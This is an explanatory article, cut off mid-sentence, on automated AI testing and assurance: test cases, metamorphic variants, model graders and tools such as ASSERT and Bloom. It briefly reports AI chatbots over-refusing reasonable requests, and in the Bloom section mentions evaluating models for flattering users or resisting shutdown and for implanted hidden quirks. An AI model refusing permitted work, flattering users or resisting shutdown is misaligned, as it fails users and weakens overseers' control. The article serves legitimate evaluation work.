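# Automated AI assurance platforms: generating test inputs, running benchmarks and grading outputs with models

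## What an automated AI assurance platform does

An automated AI assurance platform is software that tests an AI system on far more inputs than people could easily check by hand. It generates or loads the inputs, runs them through the system, grades the outputs and gathers the grades into a report. The grader is very often an AI model. Developers use these platforms before a release and after later changes, and outside testers use them to check systems they didn't build.

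### Testing, evaluation and assurance

The word "assurance" came from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements imply and communicating the findings. The purpose is to give others good grounds for deciding how far to trust the system. Assurance differs from advertising, which can raise trust without justifying it, and an honest assurance exercise may lower trust.

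*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British government departments, distinguishes testing, which generates evidence, from evaluation, which interprets that evidence in context, and assurance, which gives confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. If a shop uses a chatbot to answer customers' refund questions, testing means sending it questions and recording which replies misstate the refund policy. If 6% do, evaluation means judging whether that rate is tolerable, which depends on how serious the mistakes are. Wrongly refusing a customer a £200 refund is worse than telling one that a credit note lasts 11 months when it lasts 12. Assurance begins when the shop presents the evidence and its interpretation to someone who has to rely on them, such as the bank that handles its card payments.

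The same framework also uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the AI model inside it. This distinction is hard to maintain for a shop's chatbot, because a wrong reply may come from the model, the shop's instructions to it or an out-of-date policy page, and the reply alone seldom shows which.

### One question, from input to report

Suppose the shop refunds unopened goods for 30 days after purchase and gives store credit from day 31 to day 60. One test input is the question "I bought headphones 40 days ago and never opened the box. Can I get my money back?" It becomes a *test case* when somebody adds what a grader needs to judge the reply, which here is the criterion that the chatbot must decline a cash refund and offer store credit.

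The *harness*, the software that runs the test, sends the question to the *target system*, the model or application under test. For the shop, that should be the whole chatbot, including the shop's instructions and the chatbot's access to orders and policies. The chatbot replies, "You're past our 30-day window, so I can't refund your card, but I can give you store credit for the full price." The harness stores the reply with the model version and settings so that someone can later trace a bad grade to its cause. If the chatbot can also make payments, the record has to include them, because a chatbot that declines a refund but sends the money anyway has failed, and its reply alone wouldn't reveal the failure.

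The harness then passes the reply to the *grader*, which is a fixed rule, person or model that scores outputs. The grader compares the reply with the criterion and returns a pass. A *metric* combines many grades into one figure, such as the share of replies that pass. In the *report*, the headphones question might appear as a single line: "unopened goods after day 30, 13 of 15 replies acceptable". A useful report also lets the reader open the two replies that failed.

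### Three thousand outputs

The shop's testers start with 200 questions. For each one they make four *variants*, which are copies of a test input changed in a controlled way, for example by adding spelling mistakes. They run the original and each variant three times, because a language model can answer the same words differently from one run to the next. Each run is a *trial*. Each question therefore gets 5 × 3 = 15 replies, and the whole test produces 200 × 15 = 3,000 replies.

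The time a person would need to grade outputs depends heavily on the kind of judgement. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how much prompt wording affects test results, three students compared model answers with known correct ones, making 10,800 checks between them in about six hours each. *AlpacaEval*, an early toolkit for automatic grading, lists how long crowd workers took to choose the better of two replies, and He, Qi and colleagues timed trained annotators at a similar choice in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). Expert work is much slower. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers spent 242 hours making 3,069 judgements of legal work.

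| Source | Judgement | Time for one | Time for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | Student compares an answer with a known one | 6 seconds | 5 hours |
| *AlpacaEval* | Crowd worker picks the better of two replies | 37 seconds | 31 hours |
| He and colleagues | Trained annotator compares two chatbot replies | 56–57 seconds | 47 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyer judges legal work | 4.7 minutes | 237 hours |

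A refund reply is short, but a human grader has to check it against a policy with dates and exceptions. A fair guess is 30 seconds to a minute per reply, so grading 3,000 replies would take 25 to 50 hours, or about one person's working week. A shop could pay for that once, but it would have to repeat the grading whenever it rewrites the model's instructions, changes its returns policy or switches to a newer model. Adding a second grader to catch the first one's mistakes would double the hours.

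Model graders are much cheaper and faster than human ones. At the rates *AlpacaEval* lists, 3,000 judgements cost $900 from crowd workers and about $41 from a grader built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The GPT-4 grader would finish them in an hour and a quarter. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model grader processed 522 support cases about 15 times faster than the human annotators.

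### Where the platforms come from

Programmers were automating tests long before language models existed. In regression testing, automatic checks run after every change to a program and flag anything that has stopped working. A conventional check compares the program's output with one expected value. A chatbot can decline a refund in many acceptable ways, so AI testers had to replace that comparison.

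Language-model research contributed shared benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases on which different laboratories can compare their models. Scores also depend on how a benchmark is implemented. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, produced widely different scores and even changed the ranking of the models. Their library, lm-eval, tries to standardize the procedure as well as the questions. It can run any benchmark on any model, with default settings for each.

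Governments wanted results from somebody other than the developer. Biderman and colleagues point out that for a model without public access, the only scores are those its developer chooses to publish. The Bletchley Declaration, which countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit signed in November 2023, recommended safety testing of the most capable models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion a year, but described the quality of what those companies sell as "currently unclear". In the roadmap, the government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

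NIST, the US national standards institute, invited comments on draft testing practices until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. By July it had also started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Inspect, Moonshot and ASSERT

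Current tools differ mainly in how much of the test they supply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework in which testers build their own evaluations or choose from more than 200 ready-made ones. Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke failures. ASSERT, which Microsoft (2026) released as open source in June, generates the test from a written description of how a system should behave.

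Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* gives an example similar to the shop's case. Its support agent should issue refunds below a threshold, escalate likely fraud and decline requests outside the policy. Graders for general qualities such as helpfulness do not test those limits, so a chatbot that granted every refund might score highly on helpfulness.

With ASSERT, the shop's team would write out its refund rules in ordinary language. The software turns the text into a more exact specification and then into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours. The team can correct this list before the software uses it to generate test cases. The cases cover conditions that the team names, such as the type of customer, the kind of request or the tools available to the chatbot. The software runs the cases and records the intermediate steps along with the final reply. A model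 then grades each record, giving a verdict and a reason, and identifies the rule and the moment in the conversation that decided the verdict.

Reporting verdicts separately by type matters as much as collecting them. In Microsoft's demonstration with a travel-planning agent, the same five scenarios gave 40% over-refusal and 60% policy violation. A team that saw only an average would not have known that its agent was both too strict and too lax. The shop faces the same two errors when refunds are wrongly denied or wrongly granted.

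Microsoft has tested ASSERT internally on five behaviours and three target models. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a simpler in-house method, and included about half as many cases on which every model behaved alike. Because both methods were Microsoft's, the result is better evidence for writing out the specification carefully than for how ASSERT compares with other tools.

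Across more than ten behaviours, model graders and people typically agreed on 80 to 90% of the sampled cases, while people agreed with one another on about 90%. If those rates held for the refund chatbot, a model grader would disagree with a person on about 300 to 600 of the 3,000 outputs, and a second person would disagree with the first on about 300. Microsoft warns that model graders can be unreliable where a policy distinction is subtle, and that nobody should treat an ASSERT result as a compliance certification.

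### Grading without a person

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside testers, in July 2026. It defines automated evaluations as those with scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". (The Network uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks, whereas the British framework uses it for the interpretation of results.) People still choose the questions and write the criteria, and under the guidance they should also validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The grader can be an AI model, but a program that compares multiple-choice answers with a key also qualifies.

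The guidance warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine scores easily. The shop, for example, might count the replies that mention "30 days", even though that count shows little about whether the customer got the right answer.

Judging the answer itself is harder. "It's too late for a refund, but you can have the full amount as credit" means much the same as the chatbot's reply about the headphones, in different words. "It's not too late for a refund, so you can have the full amount as credit on your card" repeats most of that sentence but reverses its meaning. A program that counted shared words would get both comparisons wrong. Comparing such sentences correctly takes some grasp of meaning, and language models are the best automatic tools for that. Biderman and colleagues named this the "Key Problem" because the tools that could settle whether two sentences say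 the same thing are "the very models we are seeking to evaluate".

Testers can avoid grading free text by limiting the possible answers. A shop could make its chatbot choose between "refund", "credit" and "neither", and check the choice with a few lines of code. But customers receive prose, and a chatbot that picks the right option may still explain it wrongly. The shop could have people grade the prose, which would take a week or so per run, but Biderman and colleagues note that human assessments can be flawed and biased. They also describe model graders, the remaining option, as "known to be flawed".

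The grader sees the criterion and the chatbot does not, and checking a reply against a given answer is usually easier than writing one, so the arrangement is less circular than it looks. The danger is that both models make the same mistake. Suppose a criterion requires only that the reply follow the refund policy, and the policy allows refunds within 30 days but doesn't specify the start date. If the shop counts from purchase and both models count from delivery, the chatbot will promise refunds that the shop does not owe, and the grader will pass those replies, raising the score.

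## Making variants of a test input

A customer who asks about headphones bought 40 days ago should get the same answer whether or not the message contains a spelling mistake. A variant tests that expectation. It consists of a *transformation*, which makes a new input from an old one, and a *relation*, which specifies how the two outputs should compare. For the spelling mistake, the relation is that the chatbot makes the same offer both times. If it offers store credit in one reply and cash in the other, a tester can tell, without reading the refund policy, that at least one reply is wrong.

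Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, and they call the expected link between inputs and outputs a *metamorphic relation*.

### Testing without a reference answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester has no practical way to confirm that a route is the shortest, but can still check the program without knowing the correct distance. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program both ways and compare the results. If the route from A to B passes through C, the tester can also check that the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the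 total.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form. Let x₁ be the original input, x₂ the variant and f the target system. A metamorphic relation is then an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here R_in might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_out might be "both replies make the same offer". The test fails when R_in holds but R_out does not.

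The shop has already written a criterion for each of its 200 questions, so it can grade every version directly. Relations are most useful where nobody has written criteria. For example, the shop could take 10,000 old customer messages, add a typing error to each and look for replies that change. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system and rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change. A jump in the failure rate is then a sign that something has gone wrong, even if some individual failures are false alarms.

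*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea in CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language models. CheckList uses variants in invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, and in directional tests, where it should change in a certain way. It also includes small sets of conventional test cases with known answers. In a five-hour session with the researchers, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model, which rates text as positive or negative, came up with about 30 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The team had already tested the model extensively, and customers had been using it for some time. About half of the 30 tests were conventional, so variants account for only part of this result.

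### What should happen to the answer

The shop can use three kinds of relation, which differ in whether the change to the question should alter the answer and whether the change involves something about the customer that should not matter.

| Relation | Change to the question | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Add typing errors, paraphrase it or translate it into Polish | The chatbot makes the same offer |
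| Known change | Replace "31 days ago" with "29 days ago" | Store credit becomes a cash refund |
| Ignored attribute | Replace "James" with "Aisha" in the signature | The offer, conditions and courtesy stay the same |

Two replies give the "same answer" if they reach the same decision, even in different words. Cho and colleagues compared free-text outputs with an automatic similarity score, which often failed to match replies that both meant "unknown". The shop would do better to extract the offer from each reply (refund, credit or neither) and compare the offers.

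Relations with a known change catch a chatbot that ignores the details. A chatbot that offered everyone store credit would pass every paraphrase test, but it would fail when the time since purchase changed from 31 days to 29. A tester who doesn't know the cut-off date can still use a weaker version of the relation, which requires that a customer who bought the same goods more recently never gets a worse offer.

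Tests of an ignored attribute are also called *counterfactual* tests, because they check what the system would have done for the same person with a different name, sex or race. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists them under "perturbation testing", one of two ways to test for biased decisions. The other, parity testing, compares results across groups. If the shop's chatbot refunded 70% of the women who wrote to it and 60% of the men, parity testing would reveal the gap, but the cause might be that the men had opened the box more often. Changing only the name in a fixed set of questions rules out that explanation.

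Before treating a changed reply as bias, the shop should rerun the original questions to see how often the offer changes anyway. It should also check the direction of the changes. Suppose swapping a man's name for a woman's alters the offer on 10 of the 200 questions. If five changes favour the man and five the woman, chance is a plausible explanation, but if nine favour the man, the shop should investigate.

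In 2026, AIDX Tech, a company that tests AI systems, used rewording and counterfactual variants to test a feature of JobStreet, the SEEK group's job site. The feature reads a jobseeker's profile and a job advertisement, then explains how well they match. To test consistency, AIDX made 100 fictional candidates and 900 reworded profiles with the same qualifications, and a model grader scored how similar the resulting explanations were. To test for bias, it generated about 5,000 profiles that varied the candidate's race, gender or sexuality, style of English, past employers or education while keeping everything else constant. It prepared ten wordings for each of these candidates so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

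Race has no bearing on whether someone suits an office job, but a degree sometimes does. Testing cannot settle whether a different degree justifies a different explanation, so a person has to decide for each job. The shop would face the same problem if it varied the customer's country, because consumer rights differ between countries.

AIDX spent 40 working days on the project, including 15 on developing and organizing the test sets and only three on creating the fictional candidates. The form's fixed fields left little room to state an attribute outright, so the testers often had to hint at it.

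### Templates, rules and rewriting models

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I bought {item} {number} days ago and {never opened / opened} the box." With 20 items, 60 possible numbers of days and two box conditions, this template yields 2,400 questions. A program can work out the right answer to each from the values it filled in, so templates suit relations with a known change. Their weakness is that the questions all sound alike.

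Ribeiro and colleagues tested the benefit of templates in a two-hour study with 18 language-technology practitioners. Those who had templates and a list of abilities to check wrote an average of 198 cases per test, compared with about seven for those working unaided. They also found 6.2 bugs of at least moderate severity each, against 2.2. Participants who had only the list found 5.5, so most of the gain in bugs came from knowing what to look for. (The participants wrote conventional tests with known answers, but templates make variants in the same way.)

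Rules are small programs that edit an existing question, for example by swapping neighbouring letters, removing punctuation or adding an irrelevant sentence. They need almost no computing power, and a tester can reproduce their edits exactly if the program records its random choices, but they can't take the question's meaning into account.

Testers usually use a language model to paraphrase an input, translate it or change its tone. Cho and colleagues used rules for 15 of their 36 relations and a model for the rest. A model's sentences are more natural and varied than a template's, but the model may add or drop details. It may also tend to produce phrasings that it handles well, which matters if the same model is under test, as it was in Cho and colleagues' study.

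### When a rewrite changes the question

Suppose a rule that swaps neighbouring characters changes "I bought a kettle 31 days ago" to "I bought a kettle 13 days ago". The chatbot correctly offers a cash refund, but the expected answer is still store credit, so the report wrongly records a failure. A rewriting model can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. If it turns "never opened the box" into "it's as good as new", the chatbot may reasonably ask whether the customer has opened the box, and a grader using the original criterion will fail the reply.

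Such false failures are common. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on three models, the strongest of them a 2023 version of GPT-4, and found violations in 18%. They examined more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Bad rewrites were the most common cause of the false alarms. One misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. At those rates, the shop's 800 variants would produce 144 violations, about 55 of them false. Newer models should produce fewer of both, but somebody would still have to read the failures before reporting them.

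Rerunning failed tests doesn't reliably filter out false alarms caused by bad rewrites. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of these false alarms failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. A chatbot may get a fair question wrong only occasionally, but when a rewrite changes the question's meaning, the answer tends to differ from the original answer on every run.

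The shop can catch the kettle error with a few lines of code that extract numbers, dates and product names from both versions and reject any variant in which they differ unintentionally. Catching the "as good as new" error requires a reader, either a person or a model other than the one that did the rewriting. The reader looks at the variant without seeing the original and records the facts that matter under the policy: what the customer bought, when, and whether the box is open. If these facts differ from the original's, the shop should discard the variant or write a new criterion for it. People should also check a sample of the passing results, because a bad rewrite can hide a real failure as easily as it can cause a false one.

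Failures that recur across different models are another clue that a variant is faulty. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to make variants of school mathematics problems and read ten random samples from each template. After running the test, they also reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. But this clue can mislead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple questions grouped into families of variants, describes a spatial puzzle on which 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had passed a manual check for clear wording and a correct answer, so it was most likely hard for models.

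Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after testing the original questions on people, and a final audit removed 115 of them. The reasons included ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that no longer matched the original task.

### Average accuracy and accuracy in every version

Once the variants are sound, the shop can summarize the results in two ways. *Average accuracy* is the share of all versions that the chatbot answers correctly. *Accuracy across all versions* is the share of questions for which it answers every version correctly.

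The gap between them depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the chatbot is 90% accurate on each of the five versions, so 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong.

| Where the 100 errors fall | Questions right in all five versions |
|---|---|
| On every version of the same 20 questions | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Independently of one another | About 118 of 200 (59%) |
| On 100 different questions, one version each | 100 of 200 (50%) |

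The middle figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.59. Average accuracy is 90% in every row, but the shop would respond differently to each. If the chatbot gets the same 20 questions wrong in every version, that suggests a gap in its instructions, which the shop may be able to fix by adding a rule. Errors scattered over 80 or 100 questions suggest that the chatbot usually has the information it needs but uses it unreliably.

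Each customer asks once, in one wording, so average accuracy is the better estimate of how many customers get a right answer, provided that the versions resemble what customers write. Accuracy across all versions is the better guide to which parts of the policy the shop can leave to the chatbot unsupervised. But it falls as the tester adds versions, so two such scores are comparable only if both tests used the same number of versions. With ten versions instead of five, and independent errors, the same chatbot would score 35%.

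Repeated trials lower the pass rate further. If the shop required all 15 replies to a question to be right, a chatbot with independent errors and 90% accuracy per reply would pass only 21% of questions. The report therefore has to state whether one, two or all three replies to a version must be right for it to count as correct.

### From GSM-Symbolic to *Humanity's First Exam*

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew wide attention to variants in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They suspected that models had seen some of the originals in training. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the variants. Gemma2-9b, a small open model, fell from 87% to an average of 79%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the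 numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Scores dropped much more when a problem included a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". The models often subtracted those five from the total. OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the strongest models, scored 93% on the ordinary variants and 77% on those with an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copied reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

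Later work weakened the evidence for that conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, half of those eight changes were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, and they accept that their results are not significant under different statistical assumptions. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant clauses, so their findings do not weaken the evidence for those larger drops.

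The shop could easily make the same mistake. A fair test of wording has to keep the difficulty constant. If the shop's original questions give a round number of days, such as 10 or 40, and its variants give purchase dates that the chatbot has to count from, a lower score on the variants might reflect only the extra arithmetic.

Difficulty also affects how much wording matters. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on two sets of mathematical theorems and found that answers were less stable under rewording when the theorems were harder. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, which reason step by step before answering, were the most stable on the hard set. For a refund chatbot, this suggests writing more variants of awkward cases, such as a part-opened bundle with two purchase dates, than of a simple question about the 30-day limit.

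*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, provides the best recent evidence, from 18 models current in November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three variants. People got 91% of the originals right on a single attempt without tools. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those runs to calculate the chance that four runs on a question would all be right. If c of the six answers were correct, that chance is the number of ways to choose four runs from the c correct ones, divided by the 15 ways to choose four from six. A question with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, over four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 runs are right.

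The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When all 16 runs had to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gaps between models were also wider on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 runs had to be right.

Repetition and variation both contribute to the drop, and their effects can be roughly separated using the published scores. For the top five models, average accuracy is 96.9% on one try and 95.5% when four runs of the same question must succeed. Most of the fall to 86% comes from requiring success on four questions at once. Originals and variants were about equally hard across the 12 best models, so the fall doesn't show that the rewording confused them. Four unrelated questions, each with a 95.5% chance of success, would produce a joint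 score of about 83%, not much lower than the 86% the models achieved on four related ones.

These models are much closer to the refund example's 59% than to its 90%. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failure among the four questions. A tester who tried only one wording would have missed many of these faults, and a developer who fixed only the failing wording would have little reason to think the model would handle the next one correctly.

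The 86% is not a forecast for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it during development. The benchmark therefore contains more traps than everyday questions do. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 runs right 83 to 97% of the time, which is the more relevant range for a chatbot that reads messages.

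### Errors that every version shares

The expected relation between the answers to an original question and its variant can hold even when both answers are wrong. Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could count how often this happened. In their question-answering tests, the original answer was wrong in about 24% of cases, but the relation failed in only an eighth of those. The tests also found problems in a further 9% of cases where the original answer was right, though some of those were false alarms. Variants and reference answers therefore catch different faults, and a team that has both should use them together.

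A chatbot that counts the 30 days from delivery instead of purchase will give the same wrong answer when the question is paraphrased, misspelled or translated into Polish, or when the customer's name changes, so it will pass all of those tests. A known-change variant can expose the error if the question includes both dates. If a kettle arrived three days after purchase, moving the purchase from 29 to 31 days ago should change the answer from a cash refund to store credit. The chatbot would count 26 and 28 days, offer cash both times and fail the test. But writing this variant requires knowing that the period starts at purchase, as writing a reference answer would.

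A chatbot can also easily be consistent without being useful. One that told every customer to contact the support team would satisfy all the same-answer and ignored-attribute relations.

Variants also add few new situations to a test. The shop's 800 variants are still about the same 200 questions. If none of those questions involves a gift that someone else paid for, rewording them won't show whether the chatbot would refund the giver or the recipient.

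## Generating new test scenarios with a model

The shop needs a new *scenario* to find out how the chatbot handles a gift that someone else paid for. A scenario can be a single question, or include a customer with a goal, an order database and several turns of conversation. A model can write scenarios from a document, a policy or a description of a behaviour that worries the testers.

### From documents and policies to test cases

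The simplest source of test questions is the text that the chatbot should know. A case study from AI Verify Foundation describes how the testing firm Verify AI examined an insurer's public chatbot, which gives road-safety advice based on a document of about 200 pages. Verify AI cut the document into chunks with different sizes and starting points, and had a language model write questions from them. Varying the cuts helps because any one way of cutting may separate a rule from its exception, and a model given only the rule may write a question with the wrong answer.

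The grader can also check replies against the source text. In Verify AI, a model judged whether each reply matched the text in meaning, and a text-matching program checked the citation. Verify AI also counted refusals and found that many apparent errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions rather than false advice.

The test used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions on related topics that the document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile questions. Verify AI's staff worked on it for about 38 hours, and the fees for commercial models were less than £1,000.

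*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) divides question writing into two steps. A model first lists the topics in a chunk of a document, then writes one question for each topic, with an answer and a justification. The justification is meant to make the model less likely to write a wrong answer, and it never appears in the test.

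A policy allows a more systematic method, because its rules can be combined. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used a test generator called IntellAgent for its experiments. IntellAgent has a model split a policy into rules and estimate how likely each pair is to come up in the same conversation. It then takes a random walk through the resulting network of rules, and a model writes a customer request that involves the rules on the path, along with the behaviour expected of the chatbot. IntellAgent also fills a database with matching customers and orders. For the shop, a walk might link the store-credit rule to a rule about bundles, producing a customer who bought a camera and lens together 35 days ago and wants to return only the lens.

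### Bloom's four stages

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom starts from a behaviour, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain that the tester defines the test in a *seed file*, which contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and settings such as the maximum number of turns. A different seed produces a different test, so they ask users to cite the seed with every result.

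Suppose the shop wants to know whether its chatbot grants refunds outside the policy when customers press for them. In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it comes about. Later stages reuse this account to keep their output on topic.

In the *ideation* stage, a model writes the scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the simulated customer, the target's instructions, the available tools and an example of how the behaviour might appear. One customer might say that a staff member has already promised a refund.

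In the *rollout* stage, a model plays that customer and makes up the tools' outputs, adapting to the chatbot's replies. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

In the *judgment* stage, a model grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on how strongly it shows the behaviour. It can also score other qualities, such as how unrealistic the conversation was. Another model reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole set. Bloom's main metric is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

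The seed's *diversity* setting fixes how many of the scenarios are new:

number of distinct scenarios = diversity × number of tests

With diversity set to 0.2 and a total of 50 tests, Bloom writes 10 scenarios and four variations of each. The shop's set of 200 questions, with four variants of each, has the same structure. A low diversity setting tests whether a result holds under small changes, and a high one covers more situations.

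Bloom is a poor choice for some of the shop's other questions. Gupta and colleagues advise against using it when a grader must establish objective correctness, or when two tests must differ by exactly one word. A template is better for comparing day 30 with day 31. Because Bloom's tools are simulated, they also can't reveal a fault in the shop's real payment system.

### How well Bloom works

Nobody knows how often a given model flatters its users, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rate to compare with Bloom's. Instead, they wrote instructions that gave a model one of ten quirks, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and hid these instructions from the models that ran and graded the test. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the original, and repeated the experiment three times.

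Bloom clearly separated the original model from the altered one for nine of the ten quirks, even without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

This is good evidence that Bloom can find a strong behaviour when the tester describes it accurately. It is weaker evidence that Bloom can find subtle behaviours, because the altered models were following the same description that Bloom used to write its tests. A behaviour that a model learns in training may not match the tester's description as closely.

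To choose a grader, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate models (12, according to the appendix). They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers caution that these two probably did best partly because the team had refined the grading prompts by correcting those models' mistakes.

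Accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. A grader that scored most transcripts one point higher than people did would rank them almost perfectly, but it would turn 6s into 7s and count them as failures. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale, which is reassuring for a threshold of 7. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts each, so a tester with a new behaviour should label some transcripts by hand.

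The models that write and run the scenarios affect the results too. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote far more with a Democratic slant than the others did. For the rollout stage, they gave four models the same scenarios to run. The model with growing enthusiasm scored only one point above its original when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points above it when the other models did.

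People also notice differences in quality between models' scenarios. In *CuBEs* (2026), a study of behavioural tests set in different cultures, annotators compared pairs of scenarios from six models. They preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's scenario in 80% of its comparisons and GPT-5.1's in 28%. Each model had only 40 comparisons, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Validity, coverage, diversity and realism

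A generated suite can go wrong in several ways, and a high score for one quality may conceal a low score for another.

| Quality | Meaning | A fault in the shop's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Each case tests what it should, and its criterion is right | The criterion demands a photograph of the receipt, which the policy never mentions |
| Coverage | The suite reaches all the rules or behaviours it should | No case involves a bundle |
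| Diversity | The cases differ from one another | Forty customers ask about unopened headphones |
| Realism | The cases resemble what the chatbot will meet in use | Every customer gives the order number and purchase date at once |

The most direct check on validity is to have people read a sample. Majurski and Matuszek reviewed 120 questions that a model had written from textbooks. They found that 111 were well formed and had correct answers, but the source fully supported only 104. If the same share of the shop's 200 questions were malformed or had wrong answers, 15 would be faulty, enough to badly distort a score of 94%.

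*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates safety tests for AI agents. Two annotators reviewed 160 of its scenarios, and 95.9% of their judgements were passes. A pass required only a score of 3 out of 5, or "acceptable", for the risk label, the realism of the situation and the design of the tools.

Koren and colleagues instead use a model grader to score, from 1 to 10, how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and, separately, how well it fits the policy. The first score fell steadily as the researchers swapped expected behaviours between more of the tasks. Low policy scores led them to expected behaviours that included invented steps, left out a required confirmation or got compensation wrong. But across all their task measures, the graders' correlations with one human annotator on 50 tasks ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. That is enough agreement to help a reviewer decide which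 cases to read first, but not to replace the reviewer.

For coverage, the tester needs a list of what the suite should reach. Koren and colleagues divide a policy into N rules and count those that at least K tasks challenge:

coverage = (number of rules with at least K such tasks) ÷ N

They count a rule as covered when at least three tasks (K = 3) have the customer ask for something it forbids. A task that only touches on the rule doesn't count, because nearly every conversation touches most of a policy in some way. If the shop has 20 rules and its suite meets this threshold for 14 of them, coverage is 70%. The shop would also need ordinary requests to detect a chatbot that refuses everyone.

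Measured coverage depends on the list of rules and on the grader that judges which of them each task challenges. For 50 airline tasks from τ³-bench, a hand-made test of customer-service agents, coverage was 31% according to one model grader and 46% according to another. A suite could also cover every rule in the shop's policy and still include no scenarios involving gifts if the policy doesn't mention them. Microsoft similarly concluded from its tests of ASSERT that "coverage is largely determined upstream."

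Testers often measure diversity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

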